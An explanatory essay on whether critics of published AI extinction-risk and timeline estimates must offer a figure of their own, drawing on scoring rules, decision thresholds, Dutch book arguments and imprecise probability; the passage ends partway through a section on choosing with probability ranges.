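# Do critics of AI risk estimates owe a number of their own?

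## What the demand for a rival number asks

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized a widely read forecast of how soon AI will outdo human programmers, but declined to offer a replacement model. Eli Lifland, who had helped build the forecast, replied that the critique left out titotal's probability that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) would arrive by 2030, which Lifland considered very important for deciding what to do.

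Researchers, executives and professional forecasters publish two kinds of estimate about the danger from AI. One is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, known in the field as p(doom). The other is a timeline estimate, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated ability (10% by 2028, say, and 50% by 2035). As these estimates have spread, critics have attacked both kinds, often without offering a figure of their own, and the people they criticise often answer that a critic should supply a better one.

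In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his estimate alongside 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". These estimates do not all describe the same event. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, but things could go really badly without extinction.

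AI risk estimates are subjective probabilities, also called credences. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. An insurer's figure for car accidents, by contrast, comes from counting past accidents among similar drivers. Two people can hold different credences in the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake. The rules of probability require only that each person's own credences be consistent with each other, so someone who gives extinction a 10% chance must give survival a 90% chance.

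Inside an AI company, Axios notes, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something without precedent. Outsiders often miss this. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, compares the listener to a client whose financial adviser puts the chance of ruin at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the guess was sincere, because experts who quote probabilities about their own field have usually calculated them.

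### Where the figures come from

Most figures for AI catastrophe come from asking people who have thought about the matter for their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, contrast this with two better-founded methods. A forecaster can count past cases, as insurers do, or reason from a trusted theory. Astronomers do some of both for asteroids, using physics to extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have seen to the large ones nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has neither a comparable set of past cases nor such a theory, which leaves "feelings dressed up as numbers".

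People who give such numbers anyway think a rough guess is better than none, which explains much of the pressure on critics. In the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, people customarily make estimates even when they know little. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* illustrates the custom with the population of Tanzania. Few people know it, but anyone can tell that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so a guess adds some information that "I don't know" does not. titotal replies that the Tanzanian guess has natural limits, which leave room for an error of perhaps five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The probability of an unprecedented catastrophe has no such lower limit, so an estimate can be wrong by far more.

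A second method breaks the event into a chain of premises and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to advanced AI arriving this century, 0.5 to its pursuing goals of its own, 0.4 to those goals being harmful, and 0.25 to its overpowering human resistance, with each probability assuming the earlier steps have happened. The product is 0.04, or 4%. Another forecaster who gives somewhat higher probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 arrives at 19%. It is easy to forget that each probability must assume the earlier steps. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by imagining six hurdles and giving him a 50% chance at each (0.5⁶ is about 1.6%). Silver later conceded that this was far too low. In titotal's view, the most likely error was treating the hurdles as independent, when a candidate who clears several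 can probably clear the rest.

Timeline estimates often rest on a fitted trend. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system can complete at a given rate of success. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, then after a time t it stands at

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T),

where H₀ is the starting horizon and T the doubling time. Say that the horizon starts at 15 minutes, and that the forecaster expects AI to match a research programmer once it reaches 250 hours, about six weeks of full-time work. That is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. METR's data, in the figures that titotal quotes, gave a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and three and a half months for 2024 to 2025 alone. The slower rate puts the date almost six years off, the faster one just under three. To get a distribution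 instead of a single date, the forecaster draws each input at random from a range of plausible values, runs the sum thousands of times, and counts how often each year comes up. The spread of the result reflects the ranges chosen and the shape of the curve, and a critic may dispute either.

### How a forecast earns a score

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. The most familiar is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. If the forecaster believes the chance is 70%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead would worsen the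 expected score to 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and scores nearer zero are better. A forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance scores −0.36 if it rains. One who gave it no chance scores minus infinity, which no later success can make up for. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives forecasters an incentive to raise their estimates of uncertain risks. It does, but the incentive is not quite a distortion. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one.

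Scoring forecasts does little to settle a disagreement about the risk of extinction. If one forecaster says 10%, another says 1%, and humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001. That gap is smaller than the one between forecasts of a 70% and a 72% chance of rain on a day when it rains. If humanity does not survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls setting a deadline and waiting "not wholly satisfactory" as a test.

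A forecaster can have an excellent record on ordinary questions and still habitually overstate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before the Brier score reliably favoured the better one. That figure assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, a rough calculation puts the number at something like a hundred thousand, which is still far more than any person will answer. This weakens any defence of a high estimate that relies on past accuracy, but it does not show that any particular estimate is too high.

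### Four versions of the demand

"Then what is your number?" can mean several things, and the person who asks does not always say which answer would do.

The simplest form of the demand is for a point probability, which is what Lifland wanted. A critic can supply one in a sentence, but it may tell the questioner little, and some of the people most alarmed about AI agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, objects that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen, and that to give a useful figure, one would have to specify what people do in the meantime. He would rather ask what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction.

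Building a rival model takes far more work than criticizing one. Ben West, a reader of titotal's critique, asked which models titotal thought had strong justification, since people must plan on some basis. Lifland challenged critics to do better, though he said critiques alone were useful too. Some critics do make their own estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, Bates reworked the conditional premises to carry the uncertainty in each one through to the final estimate, which was about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates thought even that headline figure was misleading and preferred to show the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

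A looser answer between these is a range, a bound, or only a direction, such as "lower than yours". People often give bounds in ordinary words. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former AI insiders testified at a New York City Council hearing that loss of control was "more likely than not", which is a lower bound of 50%. A range can also be the most exact way to state a belief that has no sharper value, and some philosophers have formalized this view with sets of probabilities.

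The last version is a bet. Bets work well for timelines, where the two sides can name a milestone and a date, but badly for extinction, because the winner could not collect. The usual fix is for the doubter to pay now and the pessimist to repay with interest if the world still exists. Suppose the doubter hands over $100 for ten years. An ordinary loan at 4% would grow to $148. A pessimist who sees a 10% chance that nobody will be around to collect should be willing to promise up to $164, since 90% of $164 is about $148. That is an interest rate of roughly 5.1% a year. A one-in-ten chance of extinction therefore adds only about one percentage point to the rate, and the risk that the borrower won't repay could easily have a larger effect.

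Which version of the demand makes sense depends on who asks. A fellow researcher usually wants to find the premise on which the two disagree, and a rival model, or even one disputed input, serves that purpose better than a single overall probability. An adviser to government needs to know whether the risk exceeds the threshold probability, the level above which a measure's expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A bound may be enough for that. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that forecasts of AI extinction can guide such decisions, because officials who restrict people's freedom must be able to explain the figure they acted on. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful, including for policy. AI companies face the demand too. At the New York hearing, OpenAI,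 Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was.

Journalists and podcast hosts ask almost anyone for a number, mostly to find out where the speaker stands. *In partial defence of p(doom)* accepts that the number adds little between two people who know the arguments, but holds that it is worth asking for among the many who have never heard them. Harford doubts that a "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to begin the conversation. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Others think that refusing to give a number is itself a mistake. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast's host, who asks guests for their estimates, responded to Narayanan and Kapoor and accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational belief comes in degrees that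 follow the rules of probability.

### Undercutting and rebutting

An objection can undercut a claim, by removing support for it without supporting its opposite, or rebut it, by giving reason to believe it is false. Suppose a neighbour reads a thermometer and says it is 30 degrees outside. Replying that the thermometer broke last week undercuts the claim, but it may still be 30 degrees. Pointing out that the puddles have frozen rebuts it. Pointing out that the thermometer hangs in full sun does both, because the reading is then unreliable and the true temperature is probably lower.

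Objections to AI risk estimates divide in the same way. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected to Hubinger's 10% estimate on the grounds that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. Both points are true, and both would apply equally to an estimate of 0.1% or 60%. Taken alone, they are a reason not to rely on Hubinger's figure, but not a reason to think the risk is lower than he does. Anyone his estimate had persuaded should return to what they believed before.

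Whether critics owe a counter-estimate, meaning a probability, range or forecast to replace the one they criticise, depends largely on their objection. It is natural to ask a critic who says a figure is too high how much too high it is, because that objection is a claim about the size of the risk. A critic who says the figure has no basis is instead making a claim about the evidence. That objection includes no estimate of the risk, and the critic may think nobody can supply one.

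In practice, critics drift from arguing that an estimate is unsupported to arguing that it is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor spend most of their essay on the first argument, then list reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. These reasons give the possible bias a direction but no size, so a reader may fairly ask how large it is. Audiences can also easily hear "that 10% is baseless" as "there is nothing to worry about", so a critic who means only the former has some reason to say so.

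Critics who refuse to give a number even when pressed have three main objections, each of which needs testing against the evidence. The first is that under deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake, any figure a critic produced would be as baseless as the one being criticised. The second is that some beliefs are imprecise, so a single number would misreport what the critic thinks. The third is anchoring, where a number people have already seen influences their later estimates, so a critic's figure may shift towards the one it was supposed to correct.

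## The argument that declining to give a number still implies one

People who press critics for a number answer all these refusals by arguing that anyone who has to decide what to do about a risk must treat it as either large enough to act on or too small, and so has some view of its size even without stating it.

### What a decision reveals

Suppose a government can pay C for a safety measure that cuts the probability p of a catastrophe by a fraction r. If the catastrophe would cost L, the measure saves r × p × L on average, so it is worth taking when

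r × p × L > C.

Dividing both sides by rL gives the threshold probability:

p* = C/(rL).

Suppose the loss would be $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world output, and a measure would remove 1% of the risk, so that a 10% risk would fall to 9.9%. Then rL is $1 trillion. A measure costing $1 billion is worth taking if the probability exceeds 0.1%, and one costing $50 billion if it exceeds 5%. If a critic persuades the government that the probability is 1% rather than 10%, the average saving falls from $100 billion to $10 billion. The government should still buy the $1 billion measure, because the average saving is ten times its cost, but should drop the $50 billion measure, because the saving is only a fifth of its cost.

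A critic can therefore correct an estimate by a factor of ten without changing what anyone should do. When the correction does matter, the government needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the threshold. Knowing that it is below 5% would be enough to decide on the $50 billion measure.

Choices also reveal less than the argument suggests. A government that buys the $1 billion measure and declines the $50 billion one is acting as if the risk lies somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, a fiftyfold range. Even this inference assumes agreement about r and L. An official who turns down the $1 billion measure may think that the catastrophe is very unlikely or that the measure would hardly work. If it removed only 0.01% of the risk, the threshold would be 10%, and an official who put the risk at 8% would be right to refuse.

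The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In the formula, multiplying L by ten divides every threshold by ten. With a loss of $1 quadrillion, the $50 billion measure would be worth taking at any probability above 0.5%, so the critic's 1% would no longer be a reason to drop it. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a rough ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI.

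Price also argues that a lack of data doesn't excuse anyone from making a judgment. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Neither side had many launches to count, but a manager who called the risk impossible to estimate would still have had to decide whether to launch on a freezing morning. An American court took a similar view when it ruled that the value of the harm from carbon emissions was uncertain but not zero.

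One objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price grants the point but replies that it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This reply relies on the estimates that critics dispute. If a critic shows that those estimates have no basis, Price needs another reason to think the risk is more than tiny. There may well be one, such as the number of leading researchers who are worried, but it cannot depend on their estimates.

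The argument from choice applies to people who make decisions. A physicist can point out a mistake in a safety report and leave whoever runs the laboratory to decide how much risk is acceptable. But critics of AI risk estimates often also say that governments should not spend money or pass laws to reduce the risk. They have then either placed the risk below some threshold for acting or judged the measures ineffective, and it is fair to ask which.

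### The Dutch book argument

Some defenders of subjective probability make the stronger claim that a rational person has an exact probability for every event. The best-known argument for this is the Dutch book argument, named after a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. It treats a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 60 cents for a ticket on no rain would spend $1.20 on a pair that is certain to pay $1. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit in this way from anyone whose prices break the rules of probability, but not from anyone whose prices obey them.

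The argument assumes that each person has a single price for each ticket at which they would either buy or sell it. Defenders of imprecise belief reject that premise. Someone might buy a ticket on an AI catastrophe for less than 1 cent, sell one for more than 10 cents, and refuse to trade in between, and no bookmaker could lock in a profit against them.

Even if a critic accepts the premise, the argument doesn't help them choose a number, because it requires only consistency. Giving extinction 10% and survival 90% is consistent, and so is giving them 0.001% and 99.999%. A critic could also meet this requirement without stating a number, by making consistent choices. Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* points out that theorems of this kind require people only to act as if they had probabilities, not to write them down.

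### What readers fall back on

Readers who give up a discredited estimate return to what they believed before, and that can put the risk higher as well as lower.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the consequences for reports that find a catastrophe extremely unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only the probability of X if A is true, and the probability a reader needs is

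P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw and, if it is flawed, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The assumed rate of flaws is not especially high. A statistical study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do.

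Doubt raises the risk in this example because the starting figure was so close to zero that nearly any alternative is higher. For an estimate in the middle of the scale it can move the total in either direction. A simplified form of the equation shows how:

belief = w × estimate + (1 − w) × fallback,

where w is the reader's confidence in the estimate and the fallback is what the reader would believe without it. Take an estimate of 10%, and a critic who cuts a reader's confidence in it from 0.5 to 0.1. A reader whose fallback is 1% goes from 5.5% to 1.9%. A reader whose fallback is 20% goes from 15% to 19%. The same criticism, fully accepted by both, makes one of them less worried and the other more.

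The criticism also changes what the two readers should do, though the critic has offered no number. If the $50 billion measure is worth supporting only when the probability is above 5%, the reader whose fallback is 1% should have supported it before the criticism and should oppose it afterwards. The other reader already had good reason to support it and now has a stronger one. An undercutting objection can help someone make a decision, but the critic cannot say which way it should move them without knowing their fallback.

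A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the chance of one kind of catastrophe at less than two in a billion per year of operation. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without any visible disaster. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it looked, because nobody could observe a disaster that had destroyed their own planet. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. Someone who had heard only about the flaw should have become more worried, even though the corrected analysis gave less reason to worry than the original.

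The number people fall back on when they reject an estimate can also be worse than the estimate. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes being asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano erupts within fifty years. He says 5%, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000, so his guess is some 700 times too high. Critics who expect their audience to reason this way have a practical reason to say more than "that number is baseless".

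The estimate and the fallback are often related, but the weighted average treats them as separate. A reader may hold a fallback of 20% only because other forecasters, reasoning in the same way as the one being criticized, have given similar figures. A good objection should then lower the fallback as well as w. If the fallback drops to 5% and w drops to 0.1, this reader goes from 15% to 5.5%, whereas lowering w alone would take them up to 19%. Criticism of a high estimate should raise someone's sense of the risk only if they have independent grounds for thinking the risk is higher still.

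### Made-up numbers

A stated probability also makes its author accountable. Suppose a critic calls the arrival of artificial general intelligence by 2030 "far-fetched", and it arrives. The critic can reply that far-fetched things sometimes happen. A critic who had said 5% would get a Brier score of 0.90, where lower is better, against 0.25 for someone who had said 50%. If it had not arrived, the critic would have scored far better than that person. This is a good reason to want numbers for dates and milestones, though it has little force for extinction. It also matters less for a critic who makes no forecast, such as one who says that a forecaster's code contains an error, because anyone can check the code.

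Many critics will say that any figure they gave would be invented. Scott Alexander (2013), in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, defends inventing one. He argues in part that even an invented number can reflect what someone knows. For example, a made-up 5% for the chance that a computer breaks down in a given month reflects the knowledge that computers rarely break down.

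Alexander's stronger point is that people reason badly without arithmetic. In a standard problem, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, yet most doctors say about 80%. Alexander imagines a doctor who has forgotten how common the disease is and guesses 3%. The calculation then gives about 20%, which is wrong but much closer to 7.8% than the doctors' intuition.

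The method looks more reliable in this example than it would for AI, because the doctor guesses only one input and takes the other two from data. In a chain of premises about AI, a forecaster may have to guess every input, and if four of them are each double what they should be, the product is sixteen times too high. titotal, who traces effective altruists' habit of making such estimates to Alexander's essay, accepts that invented numbers are unavoidable for extinction risks but wants people who use them to keep track of which results come from data. Alexander concedes that calculation can lead a person to give everything they own to a cult, a mistake that intuition is good at avoiding. He recommends made-up numbers as a second opinion alongside gut feeling. That is a good reason for a critic to work out a figure in private, but it doesn't oblige the critic to publish it.

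Five years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had given nearly the opposite advice in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. "Numbers should come from numbers", he wrote. If all someone has is a feeling of uncertainty, calling it "one in a thousand" does not make it that accurate, and the brain may handle the feeling better as it is. A baseball player, for example, catches a ball without calculating a probability distribution over where it will land. Yudkowsky still thought the laws of probability applied to everyone. He accepted the Dutch book argument but expected people's probabilities to be inconsistent anyway, because the calculations are often too hard for them. He thought accuracy was more important than consistency.

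Yudkowsky was himself criticising a risk estimate. He had heard a conference speaker argue against switching on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety analysis was wrong and, if it was, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine would destroy the world. Ord and colleagues used the same pair of guesses in their illustration. Yudkowsky accepted the reasoning but objected to the "air of authority" that the invented figures gave it. He also objected that they made it seem as if a better physics paper could settle the matter, although any paper might be mistaken. He offered no estimate of his own and proposed debating a general rule about banning experiments whose safety nobody can prove.

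He admitted that his position was inconsistent. A device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did, yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He preferred to leave the contradiction unresolved until he could see which of the two judgments to change. Defenders of made-up numbers can fairly answer that he found the contradiction only by trying to put a number on his belief.

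Much of the disagreement depends on how the number will be used. Alexander's doctor puts her guess into a calculation that she would otherwise do badly in her head. Comparing a risk with a threshold is also a calculation, so a rough guess can help there, particularly if it is far from the threshold. When no calculation follows, as when a podcast host asks for a guest's p(doom), the number mainly translates a feeling, and Yudkowsky's warning is more persuasive.

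### It takes a theory to beat a theory

Neither essay explains why critics in particular should have to supply something better. People often justify that demand by appealing to how science replaces its theories. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1970) argued that a contradictory experiment is not enough to defeat a theory. "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", he wrote. The better theory had to predict new facts that the old one made improbable or ruled out, explain everything the old one had explained successfully, and have some of its new predictions confirmed.

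Lakatos was describing when scientists should give up a theory, not who must produce its replacement. He noted that a better theory often arrives after the evidence that conflicts with the old one, so the scientist who reports the evidence need not be the one who explains it. His standard also fits AI risk estimates poorly. It protects theories with a record of successful predictions, because dropping them would lose something, but an estimate of the chance of extinction has no such record for a rival to match. Lakatos counted a series of theories as scientific only if it led to new facts, and most of these estimates would fail that test and so not qualify for the protection.

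Economists have a blunter form of the rule. Munger (2022), in *It Takes a Model to Beat a Model*, quotes George Stigler, who wrote in 1942 that people should use a theory that is right 51% of the time until a better one comes along. Thomas Sargent, who like Stigler won the Nobel prize in economics, said that he follows the same rule for models. Munger observes that economists often state the rule and rarely justify it. Stigler's own partial justification contains an exception, because he added that a theory that is right only 50% of the time may be less economical than flipping a coin. So a critic who shows that a theory does no better than chance has beaten it by Stigler's standard, without offering another theory.

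The rule irritates many economists. Information Transfer Economics' *It takes a model to beat a model* (2020) quotes Jo Michell, who compares the rule's defenders to engineers who admit that their bridges keep falling down but intend to go on building them until someone suggests a better way. A similar argument took place on Andrew Gelman's blog, in *Kaiser Fung on how not to critique models* (2011). Fung, a statistician, held that "a serious critique must include an alternative model" that is provably better. Gelman, also a statistician, agreed that an imperfection is no reason to abandon a useful model, since all models are wrong somewhere, but thought that people can learn a great deal from rejecting one even without an alternative. A reader mentioned the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which found no sign of the ether that physicists believed carried light. Nobody then knew enough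 to propose a replacement theory, and Einstein's came eighteen years later.

A mathematician who finds a false step in a proof has shown that the proof fails, and does not need to prove the theorem or its opposite. Similarly, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues suggest in their 2018 paper, *Economics*, that economic theory can be useful by exposing weak arguments as well as by making predictions.

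The economists' rule makes more sense when the model is guiding a decision. One of Gelman's readers objected that if someone tells you to jump off a cliff, you can refuse without suggesting anything better. Fung replied that if the advice is to jump out of a window because there is a fire outside the door, staying put is also a choice, and whoever advises against jumping should say what else to do. The person on the cliff knows that doing nothing is safe, while the person in the burning building knows that it is dangerous. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which of these situations the present resembles, and a rule about criticism cannot settle that.

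Munger gives a more practical reason to supply a model. He studied the Austrian school of economics, which holds that the economy is too complex and changeable for models of the whole economy to guide policy. He thinks the Austrians are largely right but lose anyway, because governments feel they must have a model and the Austrians refuse to provide one. In a shorter essay for AIER, an American economic research institute, he adds that their refusal leaves policy advice to economists who make things much worse. This may be good advice for critics who want influence, but refusing to supply a model does not make their objections any less correct, and Munger thinks a bad model is much worse than none.

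### Must criticism be constructive?

Philosophers have asked whether a critic in any field must offer an alternative. Geuss (2012), in *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*, takes the case of an incompetent surgeon who kills Geuss's aunt in a routine operation. Geuss can say what was wrong, that she died and should not have. He may be unable to say what would have had to be medically true for her to survive, and even less able to tell the surgeon how to operate. Criticism requires only the first of these three abilities. He suspects that people who demand more are usually moved by a moral worry that the critic is shirking responsibility, not by a flaw in the criticism.

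Applying Geuss's distinctions to a risk estimate separates three tasks: saying why a figure fails, saying what figure would be right, and explaining how to arrive at it. Someone who asks a critic "Then what is your number?" is asking for the second, but the critic may have set out to do only the first.

Geuss also argues that whether criticism seems constructive depends on who hears it. If the only real remedy for an oil company's conduct were to abolish the company, its directors would find that suggestion unhelpful, but it might still be correct. Likewise, a professional forecaster may see nothing constructive in the claim that no one should forecast AI extinction, because it leaves forecasters nothing to improve. A review of Geuss's *A World Without Why* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he sees the demand for an alternative as a way to head off radical criticism. That may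 explain some uses of the demand, but an official with a budget to spend can ask for an alternative without wanting to silence anyone.

The theory of argument gives a more exact account of the critic's duties. In an example from van Laar and Krabbe's *The burden of criticism* (2011), Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks whether he is sure. Bruce still has to defend his claim, but he may ask why she doubts it, and if she has a reason she should give it. Perhaps she suspects that arsenic could replace phosphorus. Her reason shows Bruce what he has to disprove, and she does not have to prove that anything in the tube is alive. If she says instead that he is wrong and the tube does contain life, she has taken a position of her own and must argue for it, as he must for his.

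By this standard, a critic who doubts Hubinger's 10% estimate owes only the reason for the doubt, and one who calls it too high has to defend only the claim that the risk is below 10%. Evidence that the estimate is biased upward could be enough for that, even if the critic has no idea whether the true figure is 5% or one in a million.

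## Deep uncertainty and imprecise probabilities

A critic who cannot tell whether a risk is closer to 5% or one in a million may feel pressure to pick a figure in between. Many economists, statisticians and philosophers think the critic can reasonably refuse. In their view, evidence is sometimes too thin or mixed to support an exact probability, and someone who gives one anyway is claiming to know more than they do.

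### Uncertainty without numbers

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can list what might happen but have no basis for saying how likely each outcome is. A company faces uncertainty when it launches a product unlike anything already on sale.

In the same year, John Maynard Keynes made the related argument that many probabilities have no numerical value and that people cannot always say which of two is greater (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Historical appendix*). He later wrote of matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead, or the obsolescence of a new invention, that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Forecasting when AI will make human programmers obsolete is much the same kind of problem.

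Keynes also noticed that a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, which he called the weight of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with two coins. Someone has watched one land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and has never seen the other tossed. The natural probability to assign to heads is 50% for both coins, though the person knows far more about the first.

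Defenders of exact probabilities answer that the difference shows in how easily new evidence changes the number. Suppose the person started by treating every possible bias as equally likely, then sees each coin land heads on its next toss. Their probability of another head should rise from 50% to 50.5% for the familiar coin and from 50% to 67% for the unfamiliar one. A critic could likewise say "10%, but almost anything would change my mind". This is a good account of belief, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the familiar coin.

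### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg used that preference to challenge the standard theory. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone who can bet $100 will be won if a drawn marble is red, or if it is blue, will often choose red, which has a known chance of one in three. Offered a choice between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "blue or yellow", the same person will often choose "blue or yellow", which has a known chance of two in three.

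Let r, b and y be the person's probabilities for the three colours. Preferring red to blue requires r > b. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, so nobody with exact probabilities who wanted the highest average winnings would choose this way.

Someone who thinks of probabilities as ranges might bet on red over blue, but on "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow". The chance of blue could be anything from zero to two thirds, so a bet on blue is worth between $0 and $67 on average, while a bet on red is worth $33. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth between $33 and $100, and a bet on "blue or yellow" is worth $67. A cautious person who compares the lowest values will therefore make both choices.

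The experiment shows that people dislike unknown odds, but not that they are right to do so. Some later experiments found the pattern less common than economists had supposed. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest people may suspect that whoever offers the bet knows something they don't. That suspicion would be a sensible reason to avoid the bet on blue, but not to hold imprecise beliefs about risks in general.

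### Sets of probabilities

The usual way to formalize a range is a credal set, which is a set of probability functions. Each function gives an exact and consistent probability to every event in question, and the set contains all the functions that the evidence does not rule out. The lower probability of an event is the smallest figure that any of them gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The two are linked by

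upper probability of X = 1 − lower probability of not-X,

so someone who puts extinction between 1% and 20% must put survival between 80% and 99%.

The philosopher James Joyce compares the set to a committee. Each member has exact opinions and revises them in the ordinary way when evidence arrives, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. Peter Walley, a statistician whose 1991 book is the standard work on the subject, thought the most important reason for beliefs to be imprecise was lack of information. Joyce went further in 2005 and defended the view again in 2010. He called imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence", so on his view someone who forms exact beliefs from such evidence is making a mistake.

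The committee can agree on a lot even when its range is wide. In Ellsberg's urn, the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from zero to two thirds, but every member agrees that they add up to exactly two thirds. Similarly, a critic might have no idea whether the risk from AI is 0.1% or 20% and still be confident that a certain measure would halve it.

Elga (2010) opposes this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* but gives one of the most persuasive examples in its favour. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a faster brain or a better computer would not help, because the evidence is so unspecific.

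In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler explains why dividing probability evenly when nothing favours one possibility over another fails for quantities that people can describe in more than one way. Suppose someone forecasting AI timelines knows only that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3 to 12 months. If all doubling times in that range are equally likely, the chance of a doubling time under 6 months is one in three. But the same range can be described as one to four doublings a year. If all those rates are equally likely, the chance of more than two doublings a year, which is the same event, is two in three. A credal set can include both answers.

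Ranges also arise when someone knows each probability but not how the events are related. If X has probability p and Y has probability q, the chance that both happen lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. Without an assumption about how Nate Silver's six hurdles for Donald Trump were connected, the chance that Trump would clear them all could be anywhere from zero to 50%. A critic could have accepted all six of Silver's figures and reasonably objected to his assumption that the hurdles were independent, without having a better number to offer.

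### Choosing with a range

Probability ranges can be hard to act on. The $50 billion measure discussed earlier removes 1% of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. If an official puts that risk between 1% and 10%, the measure costs more than it is worth at the bottom of that range and less than it is worth at the top.

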